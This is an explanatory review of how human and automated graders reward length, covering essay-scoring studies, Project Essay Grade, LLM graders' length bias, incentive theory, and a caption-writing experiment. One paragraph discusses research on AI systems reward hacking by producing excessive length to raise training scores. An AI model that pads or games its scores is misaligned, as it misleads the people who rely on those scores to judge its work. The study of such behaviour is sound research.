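# Length as a Stand-in for Quality: How Writers Respond to Human and Automated Graders

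## What graders measure and why length stands in for quality

A grader is a person or program that gives a piece of work a score on which pay, a mark or a ranking depends. Examples include teachers, examiners and the software that scores essays in some language tests. When researchers compare scores with word counts, they usually find that longer texts score higher, whether people or programs did the grading. That gives anyone who writes for a score a reason to write more, since adding words is much easier than improving quality.

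An exam question asks why a bridge collapsed, and two students give the same three reasons and nothing else relevant. One student uses 100 words, while the other uses 200 because she restates the question, announces each reason before giving it and repeats all three at the end. The examiner has many scripts to mark and perhaps two minutes for each. Checking whether every sentence of the longer answer adds something is slow, but its length is obvious at a glance. If the examiner gives the longer answer a higher mark for its length, length has served as a proxy for quality, meaning something easy to observe that stands in for something hard to observe.

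The second student's extra 100 words are padding, meaning added text that contributes no relevant content. People sometimes pad from habit or because they don't know what to leave out. If she did it to get a better mark, she was also gaming the grader, which means changing work to raise its score without raising the quality that the score should measure. Testing specialists call such tactics "construct-irrelevant response strategies", where the construct is the ability the test is meant to measure. In *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013) studied one possible example, "shell language", which is stock phrasing that frames an argument and would fit an essay on almost any topic.

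Length does carry some information about quality, though. An argument with examples and an answer to the obvious objection takes more room than a bare assertion. Kobrin, Deng and Shaw, in *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, a College Board study of the essay added to the SAT admissions test in 2005, point out that writers need a certain length to develop a point of view, and that the SAT's graders consider this development. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, an experiment with paid caption writers, note that longer captions often reflect more effort and capture more detail. In a timed test, length also partly measures fluency, especially in a foreign language, where a writer who struggles with each sentence has less attention left for what to say.

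Length doesn't stand in for quality in every kind of writing. Readers expect e-mails to be brief, and a long one may seem rambling. Even in the SAT sample, where essays averaged 290 words, a 220-word essay earned 11 points out of 12.

### Correlation, slope and holding length fixed

Separating the fair part of a length effect from the misleading part takes a little statistics. Of the five invented texts below, B and C are the two answers about the bridge.

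| Text | Words | Relevant reasons given | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 100 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 200 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 300 | 3 | 6 |
| E | 300 | 5 | 8 |

The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely values spread around their average. For length, we square each text's distance from the 200-word average, add the squares to get 40,000, divide by one less than the number of texts to get 10,000, and take the square root, which gives 100 words. The same steps give about 2.2 for the marks, which average 5. Researchers often report effects in standard deviations so that they can compare scores from different scales.

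Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, from −1 through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to 1. The correlation between words and marks in the table is 0.89. Its square, about 0.8, is the share of the variance in marks (the standard deviation squared) accounted for by a straight-line fit on length. Correlation doesn't measure how many marks extra words bring, and it would stay at 0.89 if the grader took a mark off every text.

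The regression slope, the steepness of the straight line that best fits the data, shows how many marks go with extra length. Here it is 2 marks per 100 words. Part of that increase comes from content, because the longer texts also tend to give more reasons. Texts B, C and D give three reasons each, and among them the marks rise by only 1 per 100 words. This smaller number is the grader's length weight, which is how many marks the score rises for a given amount of extra text when the other measured things are equal.

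We can also compare texts of the same length. A and B are equally long, so the two-mark difference between them must come from B's two additional reasons. Researchers call this holding length fixed. Among thousands of real texts, hardly any two match exactly, so researchers use multiple regression, which estimates a weight for each measured feature as though the other measured features stayed the same. It does not adjust for features that nobody measured. If nobody had counted the reasons in the table, the slope of 2 would have been mistaken for the weight of length.

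Real data show a similar but noisier pattern. In Kobrin and colleagues' sample of 2,820 SAT essays, word count and score correlated at 0.62, so length accounted for about 39% of the variance in scores. The standard deviations were 81.5 words for length and 1.7 points for score, on a scale from 2 to 12. The slope is the correlation times the standard deviation of the scores, divided by that of the lengths, so 100 more words went with about 1.3 more points. This is still a raw slope, so it also reflects any differences in quality between longer and shorter essays.

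Some students in the same study believed that merely reaching the second page of the answer sheet would impress graders. Essays that reached it averaged 7.4 points, against 5.3 for the others. After the researchers adjusted for word count, the averages were 7.2 and 6.5, so two-thirds of the gap was associated with word count rather than with reaching the second page.

### Sound rule of thumb or bias

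Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, examined whether trained raters reward length only because better students write more. They used 2,389 essays by upper-secondary students in Germany and Switzerland, who had 30 minutes to argue a case in English. If students' ability explained the link, length should add little to the prediction of scores after accounting for their English proficiency. Instead, adding word count to proficiency and background characteristics such as gender and cognitive ability raised the explained variance in scores from 38% to 62%.

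This result may not be as bad for the raters as it looks, because the measure of proficiency was incomplete. It combined school grades, tests of reading and listening, and the students' own view of their writing. None of these directly tests the skill of building a written argument, which the word count may have reflected.

So Fleckenstein and colleagues also ran an experiment. They chose 45 essays so that the short, medium and long ones had the same scores from expert raters, and asked 84 trainee teachers to rate nine each. The trainees marked long texts down, especially the weak ones. Essays that the experts had scored 2 averaged 2.33 from the trainees when short and 1.49 when long. This shows that trainees are biased against length only if the experts' scores were right. If the experts had given too much credit for length, a long essay with a 2 really would be worse than a short essay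 with a 2, and the trainees would have been right to score it lower. Fleckenstein and colleagues find it implausible that novices judge better than trained raters, and think the experts' habit of rewarding length is at least partly a sound rule of thumb. That seems reasonable, but it depends on trusting the experts over the trainees, because the study had no measure of quality independent of graders.

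The answer may also depend on what the score covers. Graders usually work from a rubric, which tells them what to look for and how many points to award. In holistic scoring they give one overall score, while in analytic scoring they give separate scores for named traits or features. Livingston explains in *Constructed-Response Test Questions* that analytic scores tend to be more consistent between graders, but good writing is hard to break down into features that are either present or absent, so tests of writing ability tend to use holistic scoring. Length can affect a holistic score even if nobody decided that it should. In one study of primary-school writing that Fleckenstein and colleagues review, length correlated at 0.62 with holistic ratings, and just as strongly with ratings of content and meaning, but at only 0.09 with ratings of grammar and spelling.

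### Project Essay Grade

Automated scoring openly relied on proxies from the start. Ellis Page, a former high school English teacher, began Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, he coined the word "trin" for an intrinsic quality that a human judge cares about, such as apt word choice, and "prox" for something a computer can count that correlates with a trin, such as the proportion of uncommon words.

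The first trial used 272 essays by students in grades 8 to 12. At least four teachers had judged the overall quality of each essay. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and an IBM computer measured 30 proxes in each, including the number of commas, average word length and essay length. A multiple regression then found the weights that best reproduced the teachers' judgments, and the resulting predictions correlated with those judgments at 0.71. In a further test on 138 essays by other students, the program agreed with four teachers about as well as the teachers agreed with each other.

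Essay length got the largest weight of all 30 proxes, 0.32. If two essays matched on the other 29 measures and one was a standard deviation longer, the program scored the longer one 0.32 standard deviations higher. Taken alone, length predicted the teachers' judgments less well than average word length did, with a correlation of 0.32 compared with 0.51. But several of the word-based measures overlapped, so the regression divided the weight among them, while length carried information that the others did not.

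Page derived the 0.32 from the teachers' marks rather than choosing it, so the program reproduced any preference for length the teachers had, whether or not it was justified. The program also made little use of word order, so it could not distinguish a developed argument from a padded one.

Page shelved the project and revived it in the 1990s, when students had begun to type their essays. Viadero (1995), in *Magic Marker*, reported that the new version predicted the average score of six human judges with a correlation of about 0.88. She also reported a worry that teachers would coach students to write longer instead of better. Page's team replied that teachers would not know which proxies the program used, because the researchers did not plan to disclose them. This is a weak defence if the public already suspects that length is one of them. One student, Nicolas Wright, got a high score for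 a grammatical but nonsensical essay about the danger that rabid aardvarks pose to a recreation club.

### Length weights that nobody set

Later scoring programs refined this method. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, list essay length among the features that early systems typically used. An LLM grader instead uses a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text. The user gives it a text, perhaps with a rubric, and instructs it to score the text or compare it with others. Much of the appeal is the low price. In the caption experiment, Almog and colleagues paid $6,480 for human grading and $11.67 for ChatGPT's.

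Anyone could look up Project Essay Grade's weight on length in a table, but an LLM grader has no such table because its score emerges from billions of parameters. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) observe in *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* that the person using such a grader may not know how or why it arrives at a score. Unless someone has trained it further on human ratings, nothing explicitly ties its scores to those of human graders. Nobody set its weight on length, so the only way to learn it is to measure how the scores change with length.

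Checking that a model agrees with people is not enough. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve LLM graders scored the same 977 Brazilian exam essays. Their correlations with the human scores were similar, ranging from 0.47 to 0.56, yet the harshest and most lenient graders differed by an average of 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. A model's average score shifted by as much as 133 points from one version to the next. These figures concern severity, not length, but a grader could also reward length and still correlate reasonably well with human scores, and a new version could change how much it rewards length.

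In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of LLM graders for medical answers, doubling an answer's length was associated with a 0.59 rise in its rubric score, after controlling for the question, the grader, the model that wrote the answer and the order of presentation. Like the slope of 2 in the invented table, this number doesn't separate padding from content, since the longer answers may have been more complete. *Judging the Judges* (2026) came closer to isolating padding by pairing answers with expanded versions that added no new facts. On an index where positive values mean a preference for the longer version, a Llama model scored +0.44 and a Claude model −0.12, so there is probably no single length weight for all LLM graders.

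The weight a grader gives to length, however, does not show how writers respond to it. One question is how people change their writing when they know, or think they know, what the grader rewards. They may guess wrong or not bother to adjust. A second is how much of a measured quality gap between two groups of texts remains when length is held fixed. A third is whether human or automated graders give length more weight, which requires scores from both on the same texts.

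## What economic theory predicts when length earns marks

Economists have a standard way to analyse a worker whose pay depends on only part of the job. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and students' own writing. Similarly, if a factory pays by the item and can't easily judge quality, workers may make more items of a lower standard. Incentive pay affects how people divide their attention between tasks as well as how hard they work.

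In the model, an agent (the worker) decides how much effort to put into each of several tasks. A principal (the payer) sees only imperfect signals of that effort and pays a wage that rises linearly with them. The full version includes random measurement error and workers' dislike of risky pay. The example below omits both because length and quality can conflict without them.

### A writer who can add words or improve them

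Suppose a writer puts effort L into making her text longer and effort Q into making it better. L counts only words beyond those the content needs, so L = 0 means a text without padding, not an empty page. The grader rewards her with

wL·L + wQ·Q

where wL is the length weight and wQ is the weight on quality. Her effort costs her

½L² + ½Q² + kLQ

The squared terms make each additional unit of effort harder than the last, as happens when people get tired. The number k, which lies between −1 and 1, measures how much the two efforts compete. If k is positive, working on either quality or length makes additional work on the other harder.

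She keeps adding length until the next bit earns exactly what it costs. It earns wL and costs L + kQ. The same reasoning applies to quality, which gives two equations:

wL = L + kQ

wQ = Q + kL

Substituting Q = wQ − kL into the equation for wL and collecting terms gives L. The same steps with the roles swapped give Q:

L = (wL − k·wQ)/(1 − k²)

Q = (wQ − k·wL)/(1 − k²)

If k = 0.5, wQ = 1 and wL = 0.5, then L = (0.5 − 0.5)/0.75 = 0 and Q = (1 − 0.25)/0.75 = 1, so she doesn't pad. Her work on quality has already raised the effort of writing the first extra words to 0.5, which is all they would earn. If wL rises to 0.8, then L = 0.3/0.75 = 0.4 and Q = 0.6/0.75 = 0.8, so she pads and quality drops by a fifth.

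Her score still goes up. With the length weight at 0.8, the unpadded text of quality 1 would score 1, while the padded text of quality 0.8 scores 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.12. Anyone who looked only at the scores would think the writing had improved.

A small length weight does no harm in this example. For any wL below 0.5, the formula gives a negative L, but she can't add a negative amount, so L stays at 0 and Q at 1. She pads only when wL exceeds k·wQ, so a grader with a length weight of 0.8 could also stop the padding by raising the weight on quality to 1.6. This is difficult in practice because quality is hard to measure.

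The damage to quality depends on k:

| k | L and Q when wL = 0.5 | L and Q when wL = 0.8 | Change in Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 and 1 | 0.4 and 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 0 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.8 and 1 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 1.33 and 1.67 | 1.73 and 1.87 | +0.2 |

If k = 0, the writer pads more but quality doesn't fall, because neither kind of effort makes the other harder or easier. Her readers may still mind the padding, which this measure of quality ignores. If k is negative, rewarding length improves quality, which could happen if people find new ideas by writing more. A positive k seems more likely in a timed exam or under a tight word limit, where padding uses up time or space that content needs. So texts that get longer after a grader starts to reward length haven't necessarily got worse.

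### What the payer should do

Holmstrom and Milgrom also work out how much a principal should pay for a measurable task when nobody can measure the other one. With the cost function above and an exact word count, the best payment per unit of length is the value of that unit to the principal minus k times the value of a unit of quality. Suppose a magazine with pages to fill values a unit of length at 0.8 and a unit of quality at 1. If k = 0.5, it should pay 0.3 per unit of length, provided that the writer still puts some effort into both. This requires her to care about quality for her own reasons, since the magazine pays nothing for it. If k = −0.5, it should pay 1.3, more than the length is worth, because the payment also brings better writing.

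Holmstrom and Milgrom get a more drastic result when only total effort matters to the worker, which corresponds to k = 1. Their example is a builder renovating a house. The owner can check whether he finishes on time but can't measure his attention to detail, and a job done without it is worthless. Any bonus for punctuality would draw all his effort to it, so the owner does best to pay a fixed wage. The fixed wage works only because they assume that people will do some work without a bonus.

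Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest in passing that their theory can explain why a publication might pay a freelance writer by the word but give its staff reporters a fixed wage. They argue that contractors, unlike employees, own the assets they work with and so have a reason to look after them. They don't spell this out for writers, but a freelancer's main asset is presumably her reputation. If she pads her articles, she risks losing later commissions, which discourages padding even though she is paid by the word.

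Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the same framework to AI systems that developers train to achieve high scores, with excessive length as one of their examples. They prove that such a system will put too little effort into any aspect of quality that the score misses. However, they give the system a fixed amount of effort, so any effort it puts into length must be taken from something else. They therefore assume that efforts compete, which k leaves open. They accept that the distortion is weaker when one kind of effort improves several aspects of the work at once.

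### When honest work is the cheapest way to score

Effort that improves several things at once can even remove the incentive to game. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a scoring rule can get people to do useful work instead of gaming. In their model, the evaluator sees only the measurable features that result from effort, not the effort itself.

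In one of their examples, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. Studying raises both marks, cheating raises only the test mark, and copying answers raises only the homework mark. To put their numbers in hours and points, suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. If only the test counts, cheating is the best use of an hour. If both marks count equally, studying is, because it adds a total of 4 points an hour while cheating and copying each add 3. As long as points add up this way, studying is the best use of an hour whenever the test makes up between a third and two thirds of the grade.

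The teacher can find such weights because cheating and copying take longer than studying to earn the same marks. A student would need 40 minutes of each to match one hour of study. If studying added only 1 point an hour to each mark, she would need only 20 minutes of each and could use the remaining 20 minutes to score higher still, so no choice of weights would make her study.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this holds generally. A scoring rule can induce a kind of effort if, and only if, no other mix of efforts produces features at least as good with less total effort. They consider every rule that never lowers the score for better features, and show that if any of them can induce that kind of effort, a simple weighted sum of the features can too.

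A grader can give length some weight without making padding worthwhile. Suppose the grader counts both words and relevant points. Developing an argument raises both counts, whereas padding raises only the word count and a bare list of points raises only the number of points. If raising both counts by padding and listing takes longer than developing the argument, the grader can weight the counts so that developing the argument is the better use of the writer's time. This isn't possible if the grader counts only words, because padding produces words faster.

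The theorem makes strong assumptions. It assumes that people either have a fixed amount of effort to spend or find each unit of it equally burdensome, and that they always use their effort in the best way. It also assumes that the evaluator knows how much each kind of effort adds to each feature, which few graders of writing know. The theorem doesn't cover graders who deduct marks for excessive length, because it assumes that more of a feature never lowers the score.

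Kleinberg and Raghavan don't think evaluators can solve the problem by keeping the rule secret. People learn about a rule by watching its decisions, and those who know how it works gain an advantage over the rest. This is another problem with the plan by Ellis Page's team to keep the proxies in Project Essay Grade secret.

### Why length deserves less weight than its predictive value

According to Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, a grader should give length less weight than the data seem to justify, even when the only aim is accurate marks and how writers spend their effort doesn't matter.

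Applied to writing, their model starts from each writer's natural length, meaning what she would write if length earned nothing. In this simplified world, natural length is a perfect guide to quality. Writers also differ in gaming ability, which is how readily they pad when padding pays. The grader sees only the total:

observed length = natural length + (length weight × gaming ability)

The more weight the grader gives to length, the more the differences between texts come from padding, and the less length reveals about quality.

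Frankel and Kartik give a numerical example in which natural length and gaming ability vary equally and are unrelated. If nobody pads, the weight on length that best predicts quality is 1. A scoring program fitted to essays by people who weren't writing for it starts with such a weight. Once writers respond by padding, that weight is too high, and a new regression on their texts would give 0.5. If the grader adopts 0.5, writers pad less and the next regression gives 0.8. With further rounds the weight settles at about 0.68, which best predicts quality in the texts that writers produce in response to it.

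The most accurate weight is about 0.59, although 0.68 looks like the natural place to stop. At 0.68 the weight fits the data as well as it can, so reducing it slightly barely worsens the fit. The reduction also discourages padding, which makes length more informative, and this gain is larger than the loss. The grader then has to resist raising the weight again, because a regression on the texts written under a weight of 0.59 will always give a higher one, 0.74.

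In the example, the average squared error of the marks is (1 − weight)² + weight⁴, where the first term comes from understating real differences in quality and the second from padding. At a weight of 1 the error is 1, no better than giving everybody the same mark. It falls to about 0.32 at a weight of 0.68 and to 0.29 at 0.59. Most of the improvement comes from allowing for padding at all, and lowering the weight further adds a little. Frankel and Kartik show that this further reduction can bring far larger gains in some cases where the weakest writers are the most eager to pad.

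The argument assumes that marks rise in a straight line with length and that the grader can commit to a weight. One large testing company might be able to make that commitment, but colleges that compete for students would each be tempted to use the scores as fully as the data allow. Differences in gaming ability also matter, because the grader could subtract the padding if everyone added the same amount.

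Frankel and Kartik treat the added length as pure gaming. If the grader also wants to measure the ability to add length, the advice can reverse. In a language test, for instance, a candidate who can write more when length earns marks may really be more fluent. In a version of the example where the grader cares about a mixture of natural length and gaming ability, length should get more than the settled weight once gaming ability makes up over 38% of the mixture. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) makes a similar point, that manipulation can improve predictions if the people who find it easy also tend to have the quality the evaluator is looking for.

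### The weights that writers believe in

The analysis so far has assumed that everyone knows the scoring rule. Real writers often have to guess it, and they choose what to write based on that guess, but their marks depend on the rule's true weights.

In the worked example with k = 0.5, suppose the true length weight is 0.5 but the writer believes it is 0.8. She pads, with L = 0.4 and Q = 0.8, and scores 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.8 = 1. She would have scored the same without padding, and with less effort. If the true weight is 0.8 but she believes it is 0.5, she leaves out padding that would have raised her score from 1 to 1.12. An observer who saw only her texts might wrongly conclude that the grader who got the longer ones gave length more weight. Almog and colleagues suspect a mistake of this kind among their caption writers, who may have thought that people prefer concise captions, although the human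 graders gave length about twice the weight that ChatGPT did.

People may not find the best way to divide their effort even when they are told the weights. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) asked 100 people to advise a family member on how to spend ten hours improving a college application. A bar chart showed the true weight of each part, and the first hours spent on a part improved it more than later ones. Of the 52 participants shown equal weights, 35 found an optimal plan, compared with only 6 of the 48 shown unequal weights.

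With two unequal parts, the best plan was to spend eight hours on the résumé and two on the cover letter, but participants spent, on average, about two hours too few on the résumé. With four unequal parts, they spent about four hours too few on the interview, the most important part. Eighteen of the 24 people in that group spent time on a LinkedIn profile, where any time was wasted.

Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute most of this to people underestimating large weights and overestimating small ones, though they allow that people may just like to put some effort into everything. Participants also had little reason to work out the answer carefully, since the family member was imaginary and the pay was by the hour. Still, if writers behave like this, they will respond too weakly to a grader who gives length a large weight, and some will pad their writing even when the grader gives length very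 little weight. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's approach to people who don't fully know the rule, but what a particular group of writers believes can't be worked out from any extension of the theory.

### Prizes for beating other writers

The form of the reward also matters. Almog and colleagues paid a bonus for each caption that ranked in the top 30% for its image, so writers had to beat other writers, not just reach a certain score. If the bonus had gone to every caption with at least 7 points out of 10, writers who expected a lenient grader could have relaxed. But a grader who gives everyone an extra point doesn't change the ranking, so expecting such leniency gave writers no reason to relax, which removes one possible explanation for differences in their behaviour.

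Ranking writers against each other doesn't remove the incentive to pad, though. Suppose ten writers compete for three prizes, and all of them produce the unpadded text from the worked example. If the length weight is 0.8 and all ten switch to the padded text, every score rises from 1 to 1.12 and the ranking doesn't change. There are still three prizes, but each writer has worked harder and quality is a fifth lower. Yet no writer can gain by returning to the unpadded text alone, since a writer who scores 1 would rank below the nine who score 1.12.

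A writer in such a contest also has to guess what her rivals will do. If she expects them to pad their work, she may pad hers to keep up, regardless of what she thinks the grader prefers. Almog and colleagues acknowledge that ranking participants may lead them to think about one another's performance, but say they have no evidence that this played a major role.

### What only measurement can settle

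Researchers can estimate the length weights from the marks that graders give. The effort that gaming takes is harder to observe, but they can estimate it by paying people to game a rule and measuring how strongly they respond. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* used this method to estimate how much effort each kind of manipulation took.

The most important cost for writing is k. When the length weight rose in the worked example, quality fell by 0.2 and length rose by 0.4. The ratio of these changes, 0.5, equals k. An experiment could therefore estimate k by changing only the weight writers believe length carries, as long as length didn't distort its measure of quality.

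Switching from a human grader to a machine may change more than the writer's belief about how much length earns. Suppose the writer in the example still believes length earns 0.5, but thinks the new grader is worse at recognising quality, so wQ falls from 1 to 0.7. Then L rises from 0 to 0.2 and Q falls from 1 to 0.6. Her text gets longer and worse even though she doesn't expect length to earn any more. To tell this effect apart from a belief that machines reward length more, researchers would have to ask writers what they expect each grader to reward, or change those expectations one at a time.

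## Experiments in which writers know who will grade them

The caption experiment by Almog and colleagues is probably the most direct test so far of how paid writers respond when a machine replaces a human grader. The researchers changed only the grader's identity and kept the task, criteria and pay the same. They didn't ask writers what they expected each grader to reward, so the results show that people write differently for a machine but not exactly why. Experiments with job applications and fundraising messages have measured some of these expectations, which helps narrow down the explanations.

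### The caption experiment

In November 2024, Almog and colleagues recruited 208 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person wrote captions for 20 photographs of everyday scenes, such as a vendor squeezing oranges. The researchers told 103 of them, chosen at random, that a human with a university degree would grade their captions, and told the other 105 that ChatGPT would. Neither group knew about the other.

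Captions had to be between 150 and 400 characters long. A sample caption of 234 characters has two sentences about a bulldog riding a wave on a bright blue surfboard. The screen showed a character count and, at the bottom, a reminder of who would grade the caption and on what criteria.

Captions could earn 0 to 3 points on each of three criteria, which were being interesting, effortful and accurate. The grading instructions didn't mention length, and nobody told the writers that longer captions would score higher. The word "effortful" may have suggested this, since a longer caption looks like more work. But both groups saw that word, so it could have made the groups write differently from each other only if they thought ChatGPT and people judge effort differently.

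Participants received $8, plus $1 for each caption that ranked in the top 30% for its image, and earned an average of $14 for about 75 minutes' work. Because the bonus depended on rank, a belief that ChatGPT grades leniently can't explain why the two groups wrote differently. In a pilot, the researchers instead paid for every caption the grader rated satisfactory, and they report that their results seem to hold under that design too.

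Ranking fixes the number of bonuses, but a writer who expected ChatGPT's scores to be erratic would still have had less reason to try. Suppose a reliable grader gives a careful caption a 50% chance of a $1 bonus and a careless one a 10% chance. Taking care is then worth 40 cents on average. If the grader instead awards bonuses almost at random, both captions have about a 30% chance, and taking care is worth almost nothing.

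The procedure Almog and colleagues describe includes no scores between rounds. Human scores could hardly have arrived in time, because the three graduate students who graded the captions needed an average of 54 hours each, and a caption's rank depended on everyone else's captions. The writers therefore couldn't learn by trial and error what their grader liked, and had only the instructions and their existing beliefs about people and ChatGPT to guide them.

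Three human grades cost about $1.56 per caption, while grading with ChatGPT cost less than a third of a cent, although one of the researchers spent a day writing and running the program. Many organisations will be tempted to switch to automated grading for savings this large, even if the writing gets a little worse.

### What the writers did

| | Human grader | ChatGPT as grader | Difference when typed and pasted captions are compared separately |
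|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 229 characters | 251 characters | Remains |
| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds | Disappears |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% | Does not apply |

The people writing for ChatGPT produced 22 more characters per caption, which is about four words, or 27.8% of a standard deviation. The whole distribution of lengths shifted upwards, so a few very long captions can't account for the difference. They also spent nine seconds less on each caption and pasted text about twice as often. The two groups didn't differ in how many characters they erased.

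Pasting accounts for the difference in time. Typed captions took nearly three times as long as pasted ones, so a group that pastes more will finish sooner even if nobody types any faster. The higher share of pasted captions would by itself lower the average from the human group's 94 seconds to about 88. Almog and colleagues found no remaining effect on time when they compared typed captions with typed ones and pasted with pasted.

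The difference in length is harder to explain by pasting alone. Pasted captions were longer than typed ones, so more pasting raises the average, but the captions written for ChatGPT were longer among both pasted and typed captions. This comparison is weaker than the original one, though, because the writers chose whether to paste. The people who type the shortest captions might also be the most likely to paste when no human will read the result. Fewer of their captions would then be among the typed ones in the ChatGPT group, which would raise the average length of typed captions even if nobody changed how much they typed.

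Pasting is also an imperfect sign of outside help. People can paste their own words from another program, or consult ChatGPT and type the caption themselves. One participant had asked it what a white umbrella in a picture was for. When the researchers asked everyone at the end whether they had used a tool like ChatGPT, only 13 of the 208 said yes. The researchers then offered participants $1 for correctly guessing whether a detection program would label any of their captions AI-written, and 29 people said it would. These 29 included half of the 26 people who had pasted in at least 18 of the 20 rounds, and 13 people who had never pasted. Some of those who had never pasted may have typed out ChatGPT's words, but others may have expected the program to misclassify their own writing.

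Another problem is that each person wrote 20 captions. People who write long captions tend to do so for every picture, so 20 captions from one person carry less information than one caption from each of 20 people. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the grader had no effect. Almog and colleagues report p-values below 0.0001 for length, time and pasting. They describe these tests as simple comparisons of averages, and mention adjusting for repeated captions by the same person only in their analysis of the grades.

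The difference in length remains statistically significant even if we assume the worst case, in which a person's 20 captions provide no more information than one. The experiment would then have only 208 independent observations, and the standard error, which measures the typical size of chance variation in the difference, would be about 11 characters. The observed difference of 22 characters is twice that, which gives a p-value just under 0.05. Since people do vary from picture to picture, the real evidence is stronger than this, but much weaker than a p-value of 0.0001 would indicate.

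The result for pasting is less certain because a small number of people did most of it. The 26 heavy pasters produced at least 468 of the roughly 636 pasted captions. If all the pasting had come from people who pasted every time, the comparison would be about 21 people out of 105 against 11 out of 103. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time.

### What writers think the grader wants

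Some people may have written longer captions for ChatGPT because they thought it counts words, but four extra words is a mild form of gaming. The ChatGPT group's captions averaged 251 characters, far below the limit of 400, and a counter showed everyone how much room they had left. Someone confident that longer captions would score higher would presumably have used more of that room.

Almog and colleagues prefer the explanation that people writing for a human grader may have kept their captions short because they mistakenly believed that people like concision. This fits the data, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results and hadn't asked anyone about length. The experiment also had no group that wrote without a grader, so the 22-character difference could mean that people wrote more than usual for ChatGPT, less than usual for a human, or both.

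Research on job applicants has filled both of these gaps, though for a different kind of behaviour. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) ran 12 studies with 13,342 participants to test whether people describe themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they think AI will assess them. In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college and rated how they would approach an unspecified task. Those who expected an AI assessor gave themselves an average of 6.00 out of 7 for an analytical approach, compared with 5.59 for those who expected a human. For an intuitive approach, the averages were 4.20 and 4.82.

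Goergen and colleagues also asked these participants what they thought the assessor valued. On a 7-point scale, their agreement that the assessor valued analytical qualities over intuitive ones averaged 5.79 for the AI and 4.19 for the human. Nobody had told the participants anything about the AI's criteria, so they relied on a general idea of what machines are like, as the caption writers must have done.

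Another of their studies included a baseline, which the caption experiment lacked. People who described themselves with no assessor in mind averaged 5.42 for an analytical approach, compared with 5.60 for a human assessor and 5.85 for an AI assessor. The increase over the baseline was more than twice as large for the AI. Participants returned at least four days later, and those who switched from one kind of assessor to the other changed their answers accordingly. If an employer had required a score of at least about 6, some 27% of participants would have qualified only when AI assessed them.

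People's answers to a survey about themselves usually have no consequences for them, so Goergen and colleagues also tested behaviour when the outcome mattered. They asked 1,789 people to rank eight of their own attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, and told them truthfully that the result would decide whether they joined a pool of research participants. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 if all four come first, 26 if they all come last, and 18 if the two kinds are evenly mixed. The median total was 18 for people who expected a person to assess them and 16 for those who expected an algorithm. The shift is real but small, with a correlation of 0.11 between the type of assessor and the ranking.

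To test whether beliefs caused the shift, the researchers tried to change them. They asked some participants to write down why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong. These people then ranked themselves much as the human-assessed group did, with a median total of 20, compared with 18 for people who got no prompt. In another study, the prompt stated that it was a mistake to think algorithms can't deal with emotion and intuition. The median total rose to 21, above the 20 for people who expected a human.

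Participants may have taken this second prompt partly as a hint from the researchers about the right answer. In a pretest, it made people's beliefs about the algorithm match their beliefs about a human assessor, but in the main study people presented themselves as even more intuitive than they did for a human. If they did take it as a hint, they were still adapting to what they thought would score well, which supports the broader conclusion that expectations about the grader affect behaviour.

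None of the 12 studies was about length, but their method could settle why people wrote longer captions for ChatGPT than for a human. Researchers could tell a random half of the people writing for ChatGPT that it gives no credit for extra words. If their captions became as short as those written for a human, the likely cause would be a belief that ChatGPT rewards length. If they stayed long, there would have to be another explanation, such as writers caring less about a machine's judgment.

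### Less effort for a machine

Almog and colleagues also suggest that people are more careful when they write for a human. A shorter caption can be the more careful one, because cutting text takes work. But the people writing for a human didn't erase more, as they should have if they had written long drafts and trimmed them. They also spent no more time on their typed captions. At most, they spent the same time on slightly fewer words, so they could have thought a little more before typing but couldn't have revised much more.

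People with a human grader may still have enjoyed the work more. In a survey after the task, the researchers asked people how happy they felt when their grader gave them a high score, leaving the money aside. The average answer was 4.41 out of 5 for a human grader and 4.09 for ChatGPT. Each person answered only once, so repeated captions don't distort this comparison. But if people saw no scores during the task, they could only imagine how a high one would feel.

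A lack of satisfaction doesn't obviously make anyone write more, either. A bored writer who types her own captions would be more likely to stop soon after the 150-character minimum. Boredom is a better explanation for the pasting, which saves effort and produces longer captions. It could explain part of the overall difference in length, but not the difference among typed captions.

Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, looked at effort more closely. In July and August 2025, they recruited 1,491 volunteers on Prolific to write messages asking people to donate to a food bank. They varied whether people or AI would evaluate the message and whether the writer was paid for its quality. The pay was one cent for each point on a 100-point scale, plus $10 for each of the 20 best messages.

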